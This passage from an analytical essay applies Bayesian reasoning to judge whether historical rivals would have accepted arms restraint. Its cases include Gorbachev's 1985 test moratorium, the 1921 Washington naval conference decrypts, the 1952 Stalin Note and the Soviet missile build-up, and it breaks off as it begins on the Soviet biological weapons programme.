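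The Soviet test moratorium of 1985 to 1987 illustrates these ideas well. On 29 July 1985 Gorbachev announced a five-month halt to Soviet nuclear testing and proposed that the United States do the same. The Reagan administration refused and continued testing. Gorbachev kept extending the halt, and Soviet testing resumed only in February 1987. According to Time, officials in Washington "disdained" the proposal as a propaganda ploy. Time's *Disarming Tiff* described them as having a propaganda problem that they hoped would quickly fade.

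The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, a conservative think tank's paper from the time, pointed out that Gorbachev announced the testing halt only after the Soviet Union had completed its tests for 1985, and just in time for the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. A rival unwilling to accept restraint would offer this kind of pause, because it gives up nothing. This is a strong objection to treating the first five months as evidence of willingness, but it is much weaker against the extensions, because a finished test programme for 1985 cannot explain a halt that lasted through 1986.

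There are also signs that the halt put Gorbachev under political pressure at home. When he extended it in August 1986, the American government's foreign broadcast monitors, FBIS (1986), judged that he aimed his speech mainly at Western critics of Reagan. But they noticed that he tried unusually hard to justify the decision to the Soviet public, and inferred that he might be under pressure to resume testing. Bowen looks for this kind of political exposure. According to Time, Gorbachev had told Reagan in a letter of 5 December 1985 that American inspectors would be welcome to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. Khrushchev had offered a few inspections in 1962, but none took place.

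The moratorium is hard to interpret mainly because an unwilling leader could have profited from an American refusal. In the example above, a government that gets no response loses 10 points. Gorbachev got no response and still won sympathy in Western Europe, which made the gesture easier to fake. A likelihood ratio of about three seems fair for the whole episode, which would raise a prior of 30 per cent to 56. (Soviet papers prepared for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, in Hoover Press' *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, listed a joint moratorium first, but documents found later are a separate kind of evidence.) Even a much higher ratio would apply only to a test halt under Gorbachev. It would not show that Brezhnev would have agreed to one, or that Gorbachev would have kept to one for ten years.

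Washington never had to decide whether the offer of a testing moratorium was sincere. The White House said in a statement of 19 December that the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack (Reagan Library 1985). An administration that holds this view will refuse a moratorium even if the offer is sincere.

### The Washington naval conference

The strongest contemporary evidence comes from an earlier race, in battleships. According to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985), Japan was spending as much as a third of its national budget on naval construction by 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, invited the other naval powers to a conference in Washington. He opened it on 12 November by proposing to stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years and to scrap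 30 American, 23 British and 25 Japanese ships.

The plan would have left the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 10:10:6. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes maintained that this was generous to Japan, because its share based on the navies as they stood was nearer five than six. He thought bargaining over each country's needs would bring back competitive building.

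Japan's delegation, under Admiral Baron Kato, wanted a 10:7 ratio. The figure seems to have started with the delegates in Washington, who proposed it to Tokyo on 16 November. The next day Kato told reporters that Japan's defence absolutely required it. A few hours later he called them back and said that Japan should have slightly more than 60 per cent. An attentive newspaper reader might have guessed that there was room to bargain.

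Hughes had a better source than the newspapers in Herbert Yardley's secret codebreaking bureau in New York, which the State and War Departments jointly funded. In 1919 Yardley promised to solve the Japanese diplomatic code within a year or resign. Nobody in the bureau knew Japanese at the time, but he found the solution in five months. This story comes from the NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, which warns that it may be only 80 per cent true. The U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* reports that Yardley's staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months.

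Yardley considered message number 700 the most important telegram the bureau ever handled. Tokyo sent it to Kato on 28 November, and the bureau had it in English on 2 December. Tokyo told the delegation to "avoid any clash" with Britain and America over the limits. As Markle reconstructs them, the instructions ranked four outcomes:

1. a ratio of 10:7;
2. a ratio of 10:6.5;
3. a ratio of 10:6, if Japan could keep the new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship and the powers reduced or froze their fortifications in the Pacific;
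4. Hughes's original 10:6, which the delegation was to avoid if possible.

These were Japan's fallback terms. On the day Yardley's bureau translated them, Kato told Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, that 10:6 was unsatisfactory and that Japan's government and parliament supported 10:7. Tokyo was meanwhile encouraging the press to support 10:7. It told the delegation that it had "guided certain suitable Japanese newspapers" and could not hold public opinion in check much longer.

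Around 10 December Tokyo gave up its demand for a 10:7 ratio. By 15 December the three powers had agreed to a 10:6 ratio, to let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, and to freeze fortifications in the Pacific. Yardley later compared the American position to playing stud poker after seeing the opponent's hole card, which he said was not very difficult.

The NSA history concludes that Hughes only had to keep pressing until the Japanese accepted American terms. This is slightly overstated. The deal was very close to the third outcome on Tokyo's list, and to get it the United States gave up the right to fortify Guam and the Philippines further. Hughes could concede this because two leading senators had already made clear that Congress would not pay for those fortifications.

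In another cable on 1 December, Japan's chief negotiator, Kato, warned Tokyo that the conference would probably fail if American and British opinion turned against Japan. He expected a naval race to follow and leave the Japanese fleet below the 60 per cent that Japan was then resisting, which he thought worse than anything under discussion. He was therefore privately on record as preferring a deal to none, which is one half of Larson's test.

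The case also shows how to combine evidence. Kato's refusal on 2 December has a likelihood ratio of one third in the table above, and the instructions have a ratio of 20. Multiplying both into a prior of 30 per cent gives 74 per cent. But this gives the refusal too much weight, because a delegation with fallback terms will nearly always begin by refusing. Once the instructions are known, the refusal should count for almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near the 90 per cent that the instructions alone give.

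Historians disagree about whether the decrypts changed the outcome. Popular accounts give Yardley most of the credit, while Markle argues that the decrypts mainly confirmed a line Hughes had already chosen. The dates support Markle. Hughes proposed 10:6 on the opening day and was still standing by it on 27 November, before the key telegram existed. Ordinary diplomatic reports also supported holding firm. Charles Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, had reported by 23 November that there was no reason for great concessions to Kato. In December he reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that the foreign minister, Uchida, would yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific settlement. The decrypts probably made it easier for Hughes to hold firm, but no record of the American delegation's private discussions shows how much he relied on them.

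This disagreement hardly matters for judging Japan. The Japanese government wrote the instructions for its own delegates, who needed to know what terms they could accept, and it had no reason to mislead them.

Some Americans at the time thought Japan's resistance over the ratio was an act. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (Teaching American History), an article from April 1922, called the quarrel "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. An American military intelligence summary of October 1921 lends this some support, since it listed the fortifications as a higher Japanese priority than the ratio. But the article also says Japan had a carefully prepared plan, while the cables show that the Japanese government entered the conference without any guidelines on ratios and then argued with its own delegation for weeks. Japan was willing to accept restraint on these terms, which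 included something it badly wanted.

A single intercept can mislead. Documents published by Aberystwyth University include two Japanese telegrams that British codebreakers read during the London naval conference of 1930. In one, from the opening weeks, the admiralty in Tokyo demanded firmness from the delegates. In the other, near the end, the delegation told the foreign minister that it was willing to compromise. An analyst who had only the admiralty's telegram would have judged Japan unwilling to compromise, a few weeks before it signed. The Washington decrypts are so convincing partly because they form a series, with messages from both Tokyo and its delegation.

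The 1921 instructions also did not guarantee that Japan would stay willing to accept limits. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* reports that on 31 January 1934 a later foreign minister, Hirota, said in parliament that he doubted whether it was "rational to limit naval strength by ratios". The finding that Japan would accept 10:6 in December 1921 is about as secure as such findings get, but it applies only to the government of that time.

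### Small agreements as tests

A government can make offers and watch how its rival responds, even though it may not be able to read the rival's instructions. The small agreements that Larson recommends are a low-risk way of doing this. An agreement is a good test if a willing rival would probably keep it, an unwilling one might well break it, the government could tell whether it was kept, and being cheated would do little harm.

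Suppose a willing rival would keep such an agreement 90 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 50 per cent. Each kept agreement then multiplies the odds that the rival is willing by 1.8. Starting from a prior of 30 per cent, three kept agreements in a row would raise the probability to about 71 per cent, while a breach of the first would cut it to about 8 per cent.

This arithmetic overstates how much the method can show. An unwilling rival has reason to keep small promises if it hopes to cheat on a large one, and once it has chosen that strategy, its third kept promise is no more informative than its first. By Kydd's reasoning, the steps have to grow until an unwilling rival would rather cheat now than wait. A government that thinks a weapon is a year away may also not have time for three small agreements.

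In 1985 each side made an offer that could have helped to test the other's intentions. The White House invited Soviet experts to measure an American nuclear explosion with any instruments they needed, without conditions, and said it would welcome reciprocal visits. Gorbachev offered inspectors access, but only as part of a joint halt to testing. Accepting either offer would have produced better evidence than more argument over motives. In April 1986 Gorbachev complained to visiting American congressmen that Washington treated his proposals as propaganda, and asked, "why not test his intentions by accepting our proposal?" To find out, the Americans would have had to stop testing. The visits would have required much less of either side, but they would have shown only whether the other would allow measurements, not whether it would give up testing.

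A rival may refuse even a modest offer for reasons that have little to do with restraint. The terms may be bad, or the timing may be wrong because of a crisis, a leadership struggle or a nearly finished weapon programme. The rival may also distrust the government making the offer, and expect it to cheat or to take the concession and give nothing in return. Sometimes a refusal is a stage in the bargaining. In January 1922 Tokyo told its delegation that it was impossible to change the text of the agreement on Pacific fortifications, but suggested an annex in the same message. Within weeks it had accepted limits on Okinawa as well.

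The table's 30 per cent chance that a willing rival refuses is therefore right only for a decent offer at a decent moment. If a willing rival would have turned down the offer 60 per cent of the time, a refusal lowers the estimated chance that the rival was willing from 30 per cent to 22 per cent, instead of 12.5 per cent.

In its statement of December 1985, the White House gave all of these reasons for refusing. It objected that verification was not good enough, and that a full test ban was a long-term aim for when the United States depended less on nuclear weapons. It also distrusted the Soviet Union, which it recalled had ended the earlier moratorium with some 40 explosions in a few weeks. Finally, it said that nuclear testing would be required for the foreseeable future, an objection that better inspection terms could not have met, though a Soviet analyst could have concluded from the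 other objections that a better offer might succeed. In August 1986, when Gorbachev extended the halt again, a State Department spokesman told reporters that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

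## Reading the rival's archives once they open

In 1921 Hughes could act on Japanese fallback terms within days, because Yardley's bureau had broken Japan's code. Most governments have to wait until the rival opens its archives, which may take decades or never happen. Historians learned much from the Soviet files opened after 1991, but they still disagree about whether Moscow would have accepted certain agreements, even where the files are almost complete.

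### Which papers bear on willingness

Five kinds of paper matter most.

| Paper | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership decision | What the government committed itself to, and when | It often gives the decision without the reasons |
| Negotiating instructions | The fallback terms | Leaders may change them by word of mouth or never write any |
| Internal drafts | Which demands officials added or dropped | The drafters may not know what the leader wants |
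| Propaganda plans | How the government meant to profit from an offer | A sincere government also plans publicity |
| Weapons orders | What the rival was building and how far ahead it had planned | A programme can run on momentum, without any current decision behind it |

Negotiating instructions are the most useful records, as the Japanese cables showed. Weapons orders are harder to interpret. A contract signed three years before an offer of restraint shows that the rival planned to build, but the rival would probably have done so whether or not it would later have agreed to stop.

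A propaganda plan is weak evidence that an offer was a sham, though readers often take it as proof. A government that means its offer will also want public credit for it. If a willing government would write such a plan 80 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 95 per cent of the time, finding one lowers a 30 per cent prior that the government was willing only to about 27 per cent. Plans for what to do if the other side said yes are more revealing, because a government that wants an agreement needs a delegation, a timetable and a list of concessions, while one that expects a refusal does not.

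Officials also write for their superiors. They give the reasons they expect their superiors to like and leave out the ones that could get them into trouble. Where several drafts survive, a historian can partly correct for this by comparing what officials wrote to one another with what they sent up.

### How the Soviet and Chinese archives opened and narrowed

For most of the Cold War, Western scholars had little evidence to work with. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway recalls relying on official statements, "very opaque military literature" and whatever the American government released about Soviet forces. Even the Pentagon's historians, with access to secret files, had to rely on "inferences drawn by long chains of logic", according to the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994).

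Access improved quickly but unevenly from the late 1980s. Holloway reported that by 1994 researchers could use at least parts of the Foreign Ministry archive, the State Archive and two archives with records of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The most important collections on nuclear weapons stayed closed, though officials sometimes published selected papers from them or gave copies to individual scholars. Holloway obtained some of his evidence this way, through Russian colleagues.

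Russian officials withdrew some archival material after releasing it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave a Moscow research institute about 300 pages on atomic espionage, and the institute prepared most of them for its journal in 1992. That autumn the Russian Ministry of Atomic Power insisted on withdrawing the issue because publishing two of the documents might breach the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. One of the two described the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945. Copies reached researchers anyway. Russian archivists later closed some party and foreign policy files that scholars had read in the early 1990s, so later researchers cannot always check what earlier ones quoted.

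Holloway compared his research to a drunk's search for his lost wallet under the lamppost. He thinks the large amount of material released since he published his history of the Soviet bomb in 1994 would have changed some things in the book but not the fundamental story. His experience suggests that histories of what a government did can hold up as archives open, but claims about what it would have accepted are more fragile, because one page of instructions could overturn them.

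China's Foreign Ministry opened its archive in 2004 with files from 1949 to 1955. It added files up to 1960 in 2006 and up to 1965 in 2008, then withdrew most of the files in 2012 and 2013. Scholars still use the many copies they had made by then. But officials chose which files to open and visitors chose which pages to copy, so historians can't assume the copies are a fair sample. The copies are also only diplomatic papers. The party leadership and the military, which ran the Chinese bomb programme, kept their own records elsewhere and never opened them to the same extent. If the diplomatic files contain no sign that Beijing might have given up the bomb, that is almost no evidence that it would have refused.

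Selective release weakens conclusions drawn from missing papers more than it weakens the evidence in the released ones. Suppose officials release friendly-looking papers ten times as readily as hostile ones. A genuine instruction containing fallback terms keeps its likelihood ratio, because officials would be equally likely to release it whether or not the government that wrote it would have accepted restraint. But ten friendly papers and no hostile ones prove very little if officials held the hostile ones back. One friendly paper also proves little if officials withheld the covering letter that explained its purpose.

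### Stalin's offer of a united Germany

The most thoroughly studied case concerns an army and an alliance rather than a new weapon, but it raises the same question of whether a rival was willing to accept restraint. In 1949 occupied Germany became two states, the Federal Republic in the west and the Soviet-controlled German Democratic Republic in the east. By early 1952 the Western powers were close to signing treaties that would put West German soldiers into a European army. On 10 March the Soviet government sent the Western powers a proposal, now known as the Stalin Note, for a peace treaty with a single German state.

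GHDI's *Soviet Draft of a German Peace Treaty* (1952) gives the terms Moscow proposed. All occupying forces would leave within a year of the treaty taking effect. Germany could have armed forces to defend itself, but could not join an alliance directed against any country that had fought it in the war. It would keep the borders set at the Potsdam Conference of 1945, which meant giving up large eastern territories. Organisations "inimical to democracy and to the maintenance of peace" would be illegal. The four powers would discuss how to form an all-German government, but the note did not mention free elections.

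John McCloy, the American high commissioner in West Germany, at first called it a "propaganda blast" with terms too exaggerated to be plausible (McCloy 1952, *Three Telegrams from U.S. High Commissioner John McCloy to Secretary of State*). He advised a quick reply that insisted on elections and avoided discussing the treaty terms. By 29 March he was reporting that some advisers to Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, believed the Kremlin was "in dead earnest" about drawing Germany eastwards, perhaps starting with a status like Finland's.

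The Western governments replied on 25 March that elections had to come first, and that a United Nations commission had to check the conditions for them beforehand. The exchange that followed was the best evidence available at the time. The historian Hermann Graml goes through it in the collection *Die Stalin-Note vom 10. März 1952*, edited by Zarusky (2002). On 9 April Moscow accepted free elections but wanted the four occupying powers to do the checking. On 13 May the West offered to accept another impartial body, which the four powers could appoint. Moscow's next note, on 24 May, did not take up the offer. By 23 August the Soviet government was calling any international supervision an insult to the German people, and proposed a commission drawn from the two German parliaments.

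Nobody tested the offer at a conference. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, wanted four-power talks in the spring to make Moscow reveal its intentions. McCloy reported on 3 May that Adenauer had thought about it for half the night and decided against it. Adenauer expected his cabinet to stop him from signing the Western treaties until a meeting had shown whether the Soviets were sincere. He also worried that Moscow might concede enough to justify long negotiations. The treaties were signed at the end of May.

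### What the Soviet files showed

Gerhard Wettig was the first historian to see the Soviet papers on the note, in 1992. Wettig (2015) explains in *Die Stalin-Note* that officials showed him only some of them and mostly showed later scholars other files. He thinks the combined findings give an almost complete picture.

Wilfried Loth published many of the drafts in Zarusky's collection and reconstructed how officials wrote them. The idea came from Stalin's subordinates. In February 1951 Mikhail Gribanov, who ran the Foreign Ministry department responsible for Germany, urged his superiors to prepare a peace treaty for a planned meeting of the four foreign ministers. After the talks to arrange that meeting failed, Gribanov proposed in August that East Germany appeal for a treaty and that Moscow publish its terms some weeks later. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Politburo member who oversaw foreign policy,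 backed him. Stalin hesitated before the leadership approved the plan in September.

The terms became milder over the following months. Early drafts would have required a united Germany to consolidate the reforms already made in East Germany, pay reparations, and accept four-power supervision of the Ruhr, its main industrial region. Molotov cut some of these demands in January 1952, and the rest were gone by 8 March, when the Politburo approved the final text. On 7 April, after the first Western reply, Stalin told visiting East German leaders that the West would never agree to any Soviet proposal on Germany. He said they had to organise their own state and treat the line between the two Germanies as a dangerous border.

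Loth concludes that Stalin meant the offer. Officials drafted a detailed treaty, and their superiors repeatedly removed terms the West was sure to reject. The Politburo's decisions of February 1952 named a united, "democratic, peace-loving" Germany as the goal. In late March Gribanov complained that the East German party had drafted its plans as if Germany would stay divided for ever. On this reading, Stalin had just given up hope when he made his remarks of 7 April.

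Graml read the same papers and came to the opposite conclusion. When officials explained the plan's purpose to one another, they wrote about exposing Western policy and putting obstacles in its way. They expected a refusal, and wrote in one 1951 paper that East Germany would gain politically if Bonn turned down its proposal. Graml thinks the milder terms were simply better propaganda. The remaining terms were still unacceptable, since France and Britain would not discuss a German national army outside any alliance, and hardly any West German politician would accept the eastern border.

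Wettig also considers the note a manoeuvre, and part of the dispute is over what "democratic and peace-loving" meant. Western readers took the phrase to mean something like their own system, but Wettig argues that Communists used it only for the policies of their own side. The February decisions that Loth relies on could therefore describe a Germany run on Soviet lines.

Peter Ruggenthaler went through Molotov's papers and the Politburo's decisions on Germany. In *Wielki blef Stalina* (2009), he calls Stalin's 1952 note on Germany a manoeuvre against West German rearmament and declares the long dispute over it settled. His main new evidence is a remark by Andrei Gromyko, then deputy foreign minister, that the note would further complicate the position of the three Western powers and the Bonn government.

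Steininger (2008), who had published the British and American files in 1985, objects in *Rezension Peter Ruggenthaler (Hrsg.), Stalins großer Bluff* that the note would have complicated the Western position whether or not Stalin meant it. This is a good objection, because a willing and an unwilling government could both have written Gromyko's sentence, so the sentence's likelihood ratio is close to one.

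Other evidence in Ruggenthaler's book is stronger. By Steininger's account, Walter Ulbricht, the East German party leader, had suggested proposing a neutral Germany to expose the "American warmongers". The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, took up the idea once he was convinced that the Western powers would refuse neutrality. Soviet agents were well placed in the French foreign ministry, so the Soviet leaders had unusually good reason to think that their proposal would fail and that they risked nothing by making it.

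Ruggenthaler also uses Austria as a cross-check. On 13 March 1952 the West proposed a short treaty to end the occupation there, and Moscow did not take it up. He infers that Moscow was not ready for neutrality even in a much smaller country. But the short treaty did not mention neutrality, and Steininger regards it as Western propaganda. The Soviet silence therefore shows little about how Moscow would have answered a serious proposal.

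### Why the dispute has not ended

Most historians now regard the note as a ruse, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?*, though a few still disagree. Loth argues that Stalin wanted the treaty he proposed. Steininger argues only that a conference could have settled the matter and that the West threw this chance away. Soviet papers could refute Loth's claim without refuting Steininger's. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that an offer is false may still want to test it if they would lose little by doing so. Adenauer thought he had much to lose by testing this one, because he might have lost the Western treaties.

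The files are almost complete, but the gaps matter a great deal. Stalin could decide without writing down his reasons. As far as the published dispute shows, neither side has found instructions telling Soviet delegates what they could concede on elections. Such instructions would be the equivalent of Tokyo's cable of 28 November 1921.

Officials also changed the reasons they did write down to suit the reader. In the summer of 1951 Gribanov and his colleagues argued that Moscow had to keep the initiative on Germany. Loth notes that after Stalin hesitated, the new paper for him no longer mentioned the danger of being put on the defensive, and justified the plan solely by the wishes of the "German friends". The proposal was essentially the same. If the officials could change their reasons so easily, their talk of exposing the West may also have been partly a way to get a risky plan past Stalin,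 because if it failed they could say it had never been meant to succeed.

Stalin may not have had a settled intention at all. The Norwegian historian Stein Bjørnstad, who did some of the most extensive research in the Russian archives, concluded that the Soviet leaders had not decided whether the note was an offer or propaganda even after they sent it, and that the Western refusal made the decision for them. If he is right, no document can show what Stalin would have done at a conference, because he did not know himself. (The Russian historian Alexei Filitov has a different explanation, that Stalin mainly wanted to frighten the East German leaders into obedience by suggesting that he could trade them away.)

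The correspondence about elections is still the best evidence against the offer's sincerity. If Stalin had been ready to trade East Germany for a neutral Germany, he would have had strong reason to keep discussing elections in May, just before the Western treaties were signed, but Moscow dropped the subject. The refusal in August is weaker evidence, because the West had signed by then and Moscow had less to gain. The chance that Stalin would have accepted elections under impartial supervision in return for neutrality was probably well below even. He is much more likely to have attended a conference, but that would not have committed him to anything.

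### The Soviet missile build-up of the 1970s

People often cite the Soviet missile build-up as proof that restraint goes unrewarded. By 1967 the United States had stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main type of land-based intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union kept building, and Harold Brown's line about Soviet building and cutting reflects this. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) reports that the Soviet force, excluding older types, grew from 1,254 intercontinental missiles in 1970 to 1,416 in 1976. Its size then hardly changed, but new missiles with several warheads each replaced many of the old ones. By 1979 almost 500 of the new missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads.

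American analysts inferred Soviet motives from this growth. A 1977 intelligence estimate found no visible reduction in the Soviet programme after the Soviets reached rough equality with the United States. Some experts warned of a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, when a Soviet first strike might destroy about 90 per cent of American land-based missiles.

But the United States had only stopped adding missiles. By the mid-1970s it had finished deploying the Minuteman III, a multiple-warhead missile, and had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based missiles. The Soviet Union did not deploy its first missile of this kind until 1974. A Soviet planner counting warheads would have seen no American pause to reciprocate.

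Podvig could compare the American estimates with Vitalii Kataev's papers, which are now at the Hoover Institution in California. From 1974 to 1990 Kataev was a senior adviser to the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defence industry, and he kept copies of official documents and his own notes. In the table below, accuracy is the radius of the circle in which half of the warheads land, so smaller is better. Silo strength is the blast pressure a silo can withstand, in pounds per square inch.

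| | American estimate | Soviet papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first multiple-warhead missiles | 470 metres, later about 400 | 650 to 700 metres |
| Accuracy of the improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 400 metres |
| Silo strength | 5,000, in some estimates up to 25,000 | 1,500 at most |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | about 10,000 by 1988 (forecast of 1981–82) | 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s, then level (plan) |

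The difference in accuracy matters more than it may seem. In the standard formula, the chance that a silo survives *n* warheads is

0.5 to the power of *n* × (*R* / *C*)²

where *R* is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo and *C* is the accuracy figure. American intelligence estimated in 1981 that two Soviet warheads would destroy a Minuteman silo 75 to 80 per cent of the time. Take 78 per cent, which leaves a 22 per cent chance of survival, and suppose that this estimate assumed an accuracy of 250 metres. If the true figure was 375 metres, the exponent shrinks by (250/375)², or 0.44. The silo's chance of surviving rises to 0.22 to the power of 0.44, or 51 per cent, so about half of the American missiles would have been left to fire back. This rough calculation ignores missile failures and the older missiles in the Soviet force. Podvig's fuller one finds that the Soviet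 Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

The papers also contain evidence about motives. In the late 1960s Soviet military, industrial and political leaders fought over strategy so bitterly that people called the dispute the "small civil war". They could keep their vulnerable missiles, which were useful only for striking first, or build better protected ones that could retaliate after an attack. They chose protected silos and multiple warheads, mainly to have more warheads available for retaliation. They approved three different missiles at once, largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to save money on converting silos.

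Podvig points to where the money and effort went afterwards. Engineers tested electronics against the radiation of nuclear explosions, spent years on mobile missiles despite serious setbacks, and built early-warning radars and an automated command system. The leadership did not deploy a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate, and Podvig thinks it unlikely that a government seeking a first-strike capability would have given that up. He found nothing in the documents to suggest that a first strike was the goal, and concludes that the main causes of the build-up were the inertia of the defence industry and the lack of any mechanism to contain it.

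Kataev worked on the industrial side of the Soviet system, so his papers are better on missiles than on war plans or conversations among Politburo members. Test results showing poor accuracy could also come from a government that badly wanted accurate missiles but could not make them. The figures on capability are therefore more reliable than the conclusions about motive, though the choice to spend so much on surviving an attack is hard to explain if Moscow planned to strike first.

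Podvig's findings do not show, however, that the Soviet Union was willing to accept restraint. A programme that runs on industrial momentum will continue through a one-sided American pause, as Brown said. On that narrow question the Soviet files support the sceptics, although for a different reason than many of them gave. The files also suggest that Soviet leaders would have had trouble keeping any agreement that cut into programmes they had already approved.

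Moscow's compliance with a limit it had no plans to exceed also doesn't prove much about its willingness to accept restraint. The SALT II treaty of 1979 restricted multiple-warhead missiles only moderately, and Podvig argues that internal factors, not necessarily arms control, set the size of the Soviet force. Even a rival unwilling to accept restraint will keep a treaty that allows roughly what it meant to build anyway.

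The most interesting offer would have been a mutual ban on multiple warheads, and its timing would have mattered. According to Kataev's papers, Soviet designers began work on the three new missiles in 1969 and 1970. An offer in 1968 might have reached Soviet leaders while they were still arguing over strategy, but by 1971 several design bureaus had projects to defend that had already been approved. The files that Podvig used do not show how the leaders would have answered in either year.

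### The arithmetic of silence

In both cases historians have to decide how to interpret the absence of papers that nobody has found. Bayes' rule applies to missing papers just as it does to papers that turn up.

If, as with secret instructions, a full search turns up fallback terms 20 per cent of the time when the rival was willing and 1 per cent when it was not, a search that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.99, or 0.81. That lowers the probability that the rival was willing from a prior of 30 per cent to 26. The 20 per cent is low because several things have to go right. If a willing government writes down its fallback terms half the time, the paper survives 80 per cent of the time and researchers recognise it half the time, a search finds the terms 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, of the time.

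Now suppose that only a tenth of the files are open and that the paper could be anywhere in the archive. The chance of finding it drops to 2 per cent if the rival was willing and 0.1 per cent if it was not. Finding nothing is 98 per cent likely in the first case and 99.9 per cent likely in the second, so it lowers the estimate only from 30 per cent to 29.6. But finding the paper is still twenty times as likely if the rival was willing. Historians can therefore learn a lot from finding the right paper in a small part of an archive, but almost nothing from failing to find it there.

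Russian officials showed different scholars different files on the Stalin Note, which affects how much the scholars' combined findings can show. One scholar who reads a tenth of the files and finds no fallback terms has hardly any evidence. If ten scholars each read a different tenth and none finds any, they have together searched all the files, and the estimate falls to 26 per cent. If all ten had read the same tenth, the estimate would have stayed at 29.6 per cent.

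Finding no record that a rival would have accepted restraint is much stronger evidence of unwillingness if its officials had to write things down. Tokyo's delegates were across the Pacific and needed cables to know what they could accept. If a willing government of that kind would leave a recognisable record 80 per cent of the time, a full search that found none would lower the probability that it was willing from 30 per cent to 8. Stalin could give his instructions in a late-night conversation, so finding no record is much weaker evidence that he was unwilling.

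The figures, all rough judgements, can be combined to assess the claim that Stalin would have accepted impartially supervised elections in return for a neutral Germany.

| Evidence | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials wrote about exposing the West | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Moscow dropped the election question in May | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |
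| Nobody has found fallback terms on elections | 80% | 99% | 0.81 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives about 0.24. A historian who starts with a 30 per cent probability that the offer was genuine ends at about 9 per cent. One who believes, as Loth does, that Stalin had wanted a united Germany since 1945 might start at 60 per cent and would end at about 26. Both would think the offer was probably not genuine, but the second has some reason to keep looking. Both results are probably a little too low, because the three pieces of evidence are not fully independent: officials who expected a refusal had less reason to draft concessions.

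If historians found an authentic Soviet brief for a four-power conference that allowed impartial supervision, it would replace the last row of the table. With the ratio of 20 used above, the first historian's estimate would rise from 9 per cent to about 72.

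## Weighing defectors and former officials

Nobody has found a document setting out what Stalin would have conceded on German elections, and he may never have asked for one. Where documents are missing, historians can turn to witnesses. Some are officials or scientists who defected and told what they knew, often while the race was still going on. Others stayed and talked once it was over. Both can know things that were never written down. They also forget, guess, exaggerate their own role and sometimes lie, and governments have made very serious mistakes by believing witnesses who told them what they already thought.

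### Six checks

Six questions expose most of the trouble:

1. Did the witness take part in the decision, or only in the work that followed from it?
2. What does the witness gain if people believe the story?
3. When did the witness first tell it, and has it grown since?
4. Does it contain details that somebody can check?
5. Do other sources agree, and did they learn it separately?
6. Does the claim cost the witness anything?

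A witness's access to the decision matters most when the claim is about restraint. An engineer can describe exactly what he built, but he usually knows only from rumour whether his leaders would have traded it away. Soviet secrecy made this worse. David Holloway warned in a 1994 article for the Cold War International History Project that very few people in the Soviet nuclear project had a comprehensive view of it. He also noted that memoirs often give vague dates, recall events selectively and inflate the author's role. He still called the scientists' memoirs crucial, partly because historians can check them against one another. Andrei Sakharov's, for example, are a main source on the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

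At Vector, a Siberian virus institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, only 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons. The figures come from University of Maryland slides (2013) by Milton Leitenberg, co-author of the fullest history of the programme. Igor Domaradsky, one of the programme's senior scientists, thought only a child could have failed to guess. But a scientist who guessed his laboratory's purpose still wouldn't know what the Politburo wanted from it. Pandora Report's *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) notes that even Domaradsky and the two best-known defectors did not necessarily know everything about the programme.

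Defectors are also an unrepresentative sample, because officials who trust their government rarely flee it. Suppose a defector says that his leaders would have cheated on any treaty. For illustration, assume that 20 per cent of all officials would believe this of a willing government and 60 per cent of an unwilling one. From an official picked at random, the remark would have a likelihood ratio of one third and would lower the estimated probability that the government was willing from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. But if 80 per cent of defectors would say it of a willing government and 95 per cent of an unwilling one, the ratio is 0.84 and the estimate falls only to about 27 per cent. A defector who says that his leaders would have kept their word is rarer and more informative. On the same figures, 20 per cent of defectors would say this of a willing government and 5 per cent of an unwilling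 one, so the ratio is four and the estimate rises to 63 per cent.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons, in April 1972. When it ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no such weapons, but it had run a biological weapons programme since 1928 and had just begun a new one that used genetic engineering.

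In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) recounts that he described a network of secret laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation called Biopreparat and employed several thousand scientists and technicians. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme he revealed was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. In 1992 Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States and gave a similar account from a more senior position.

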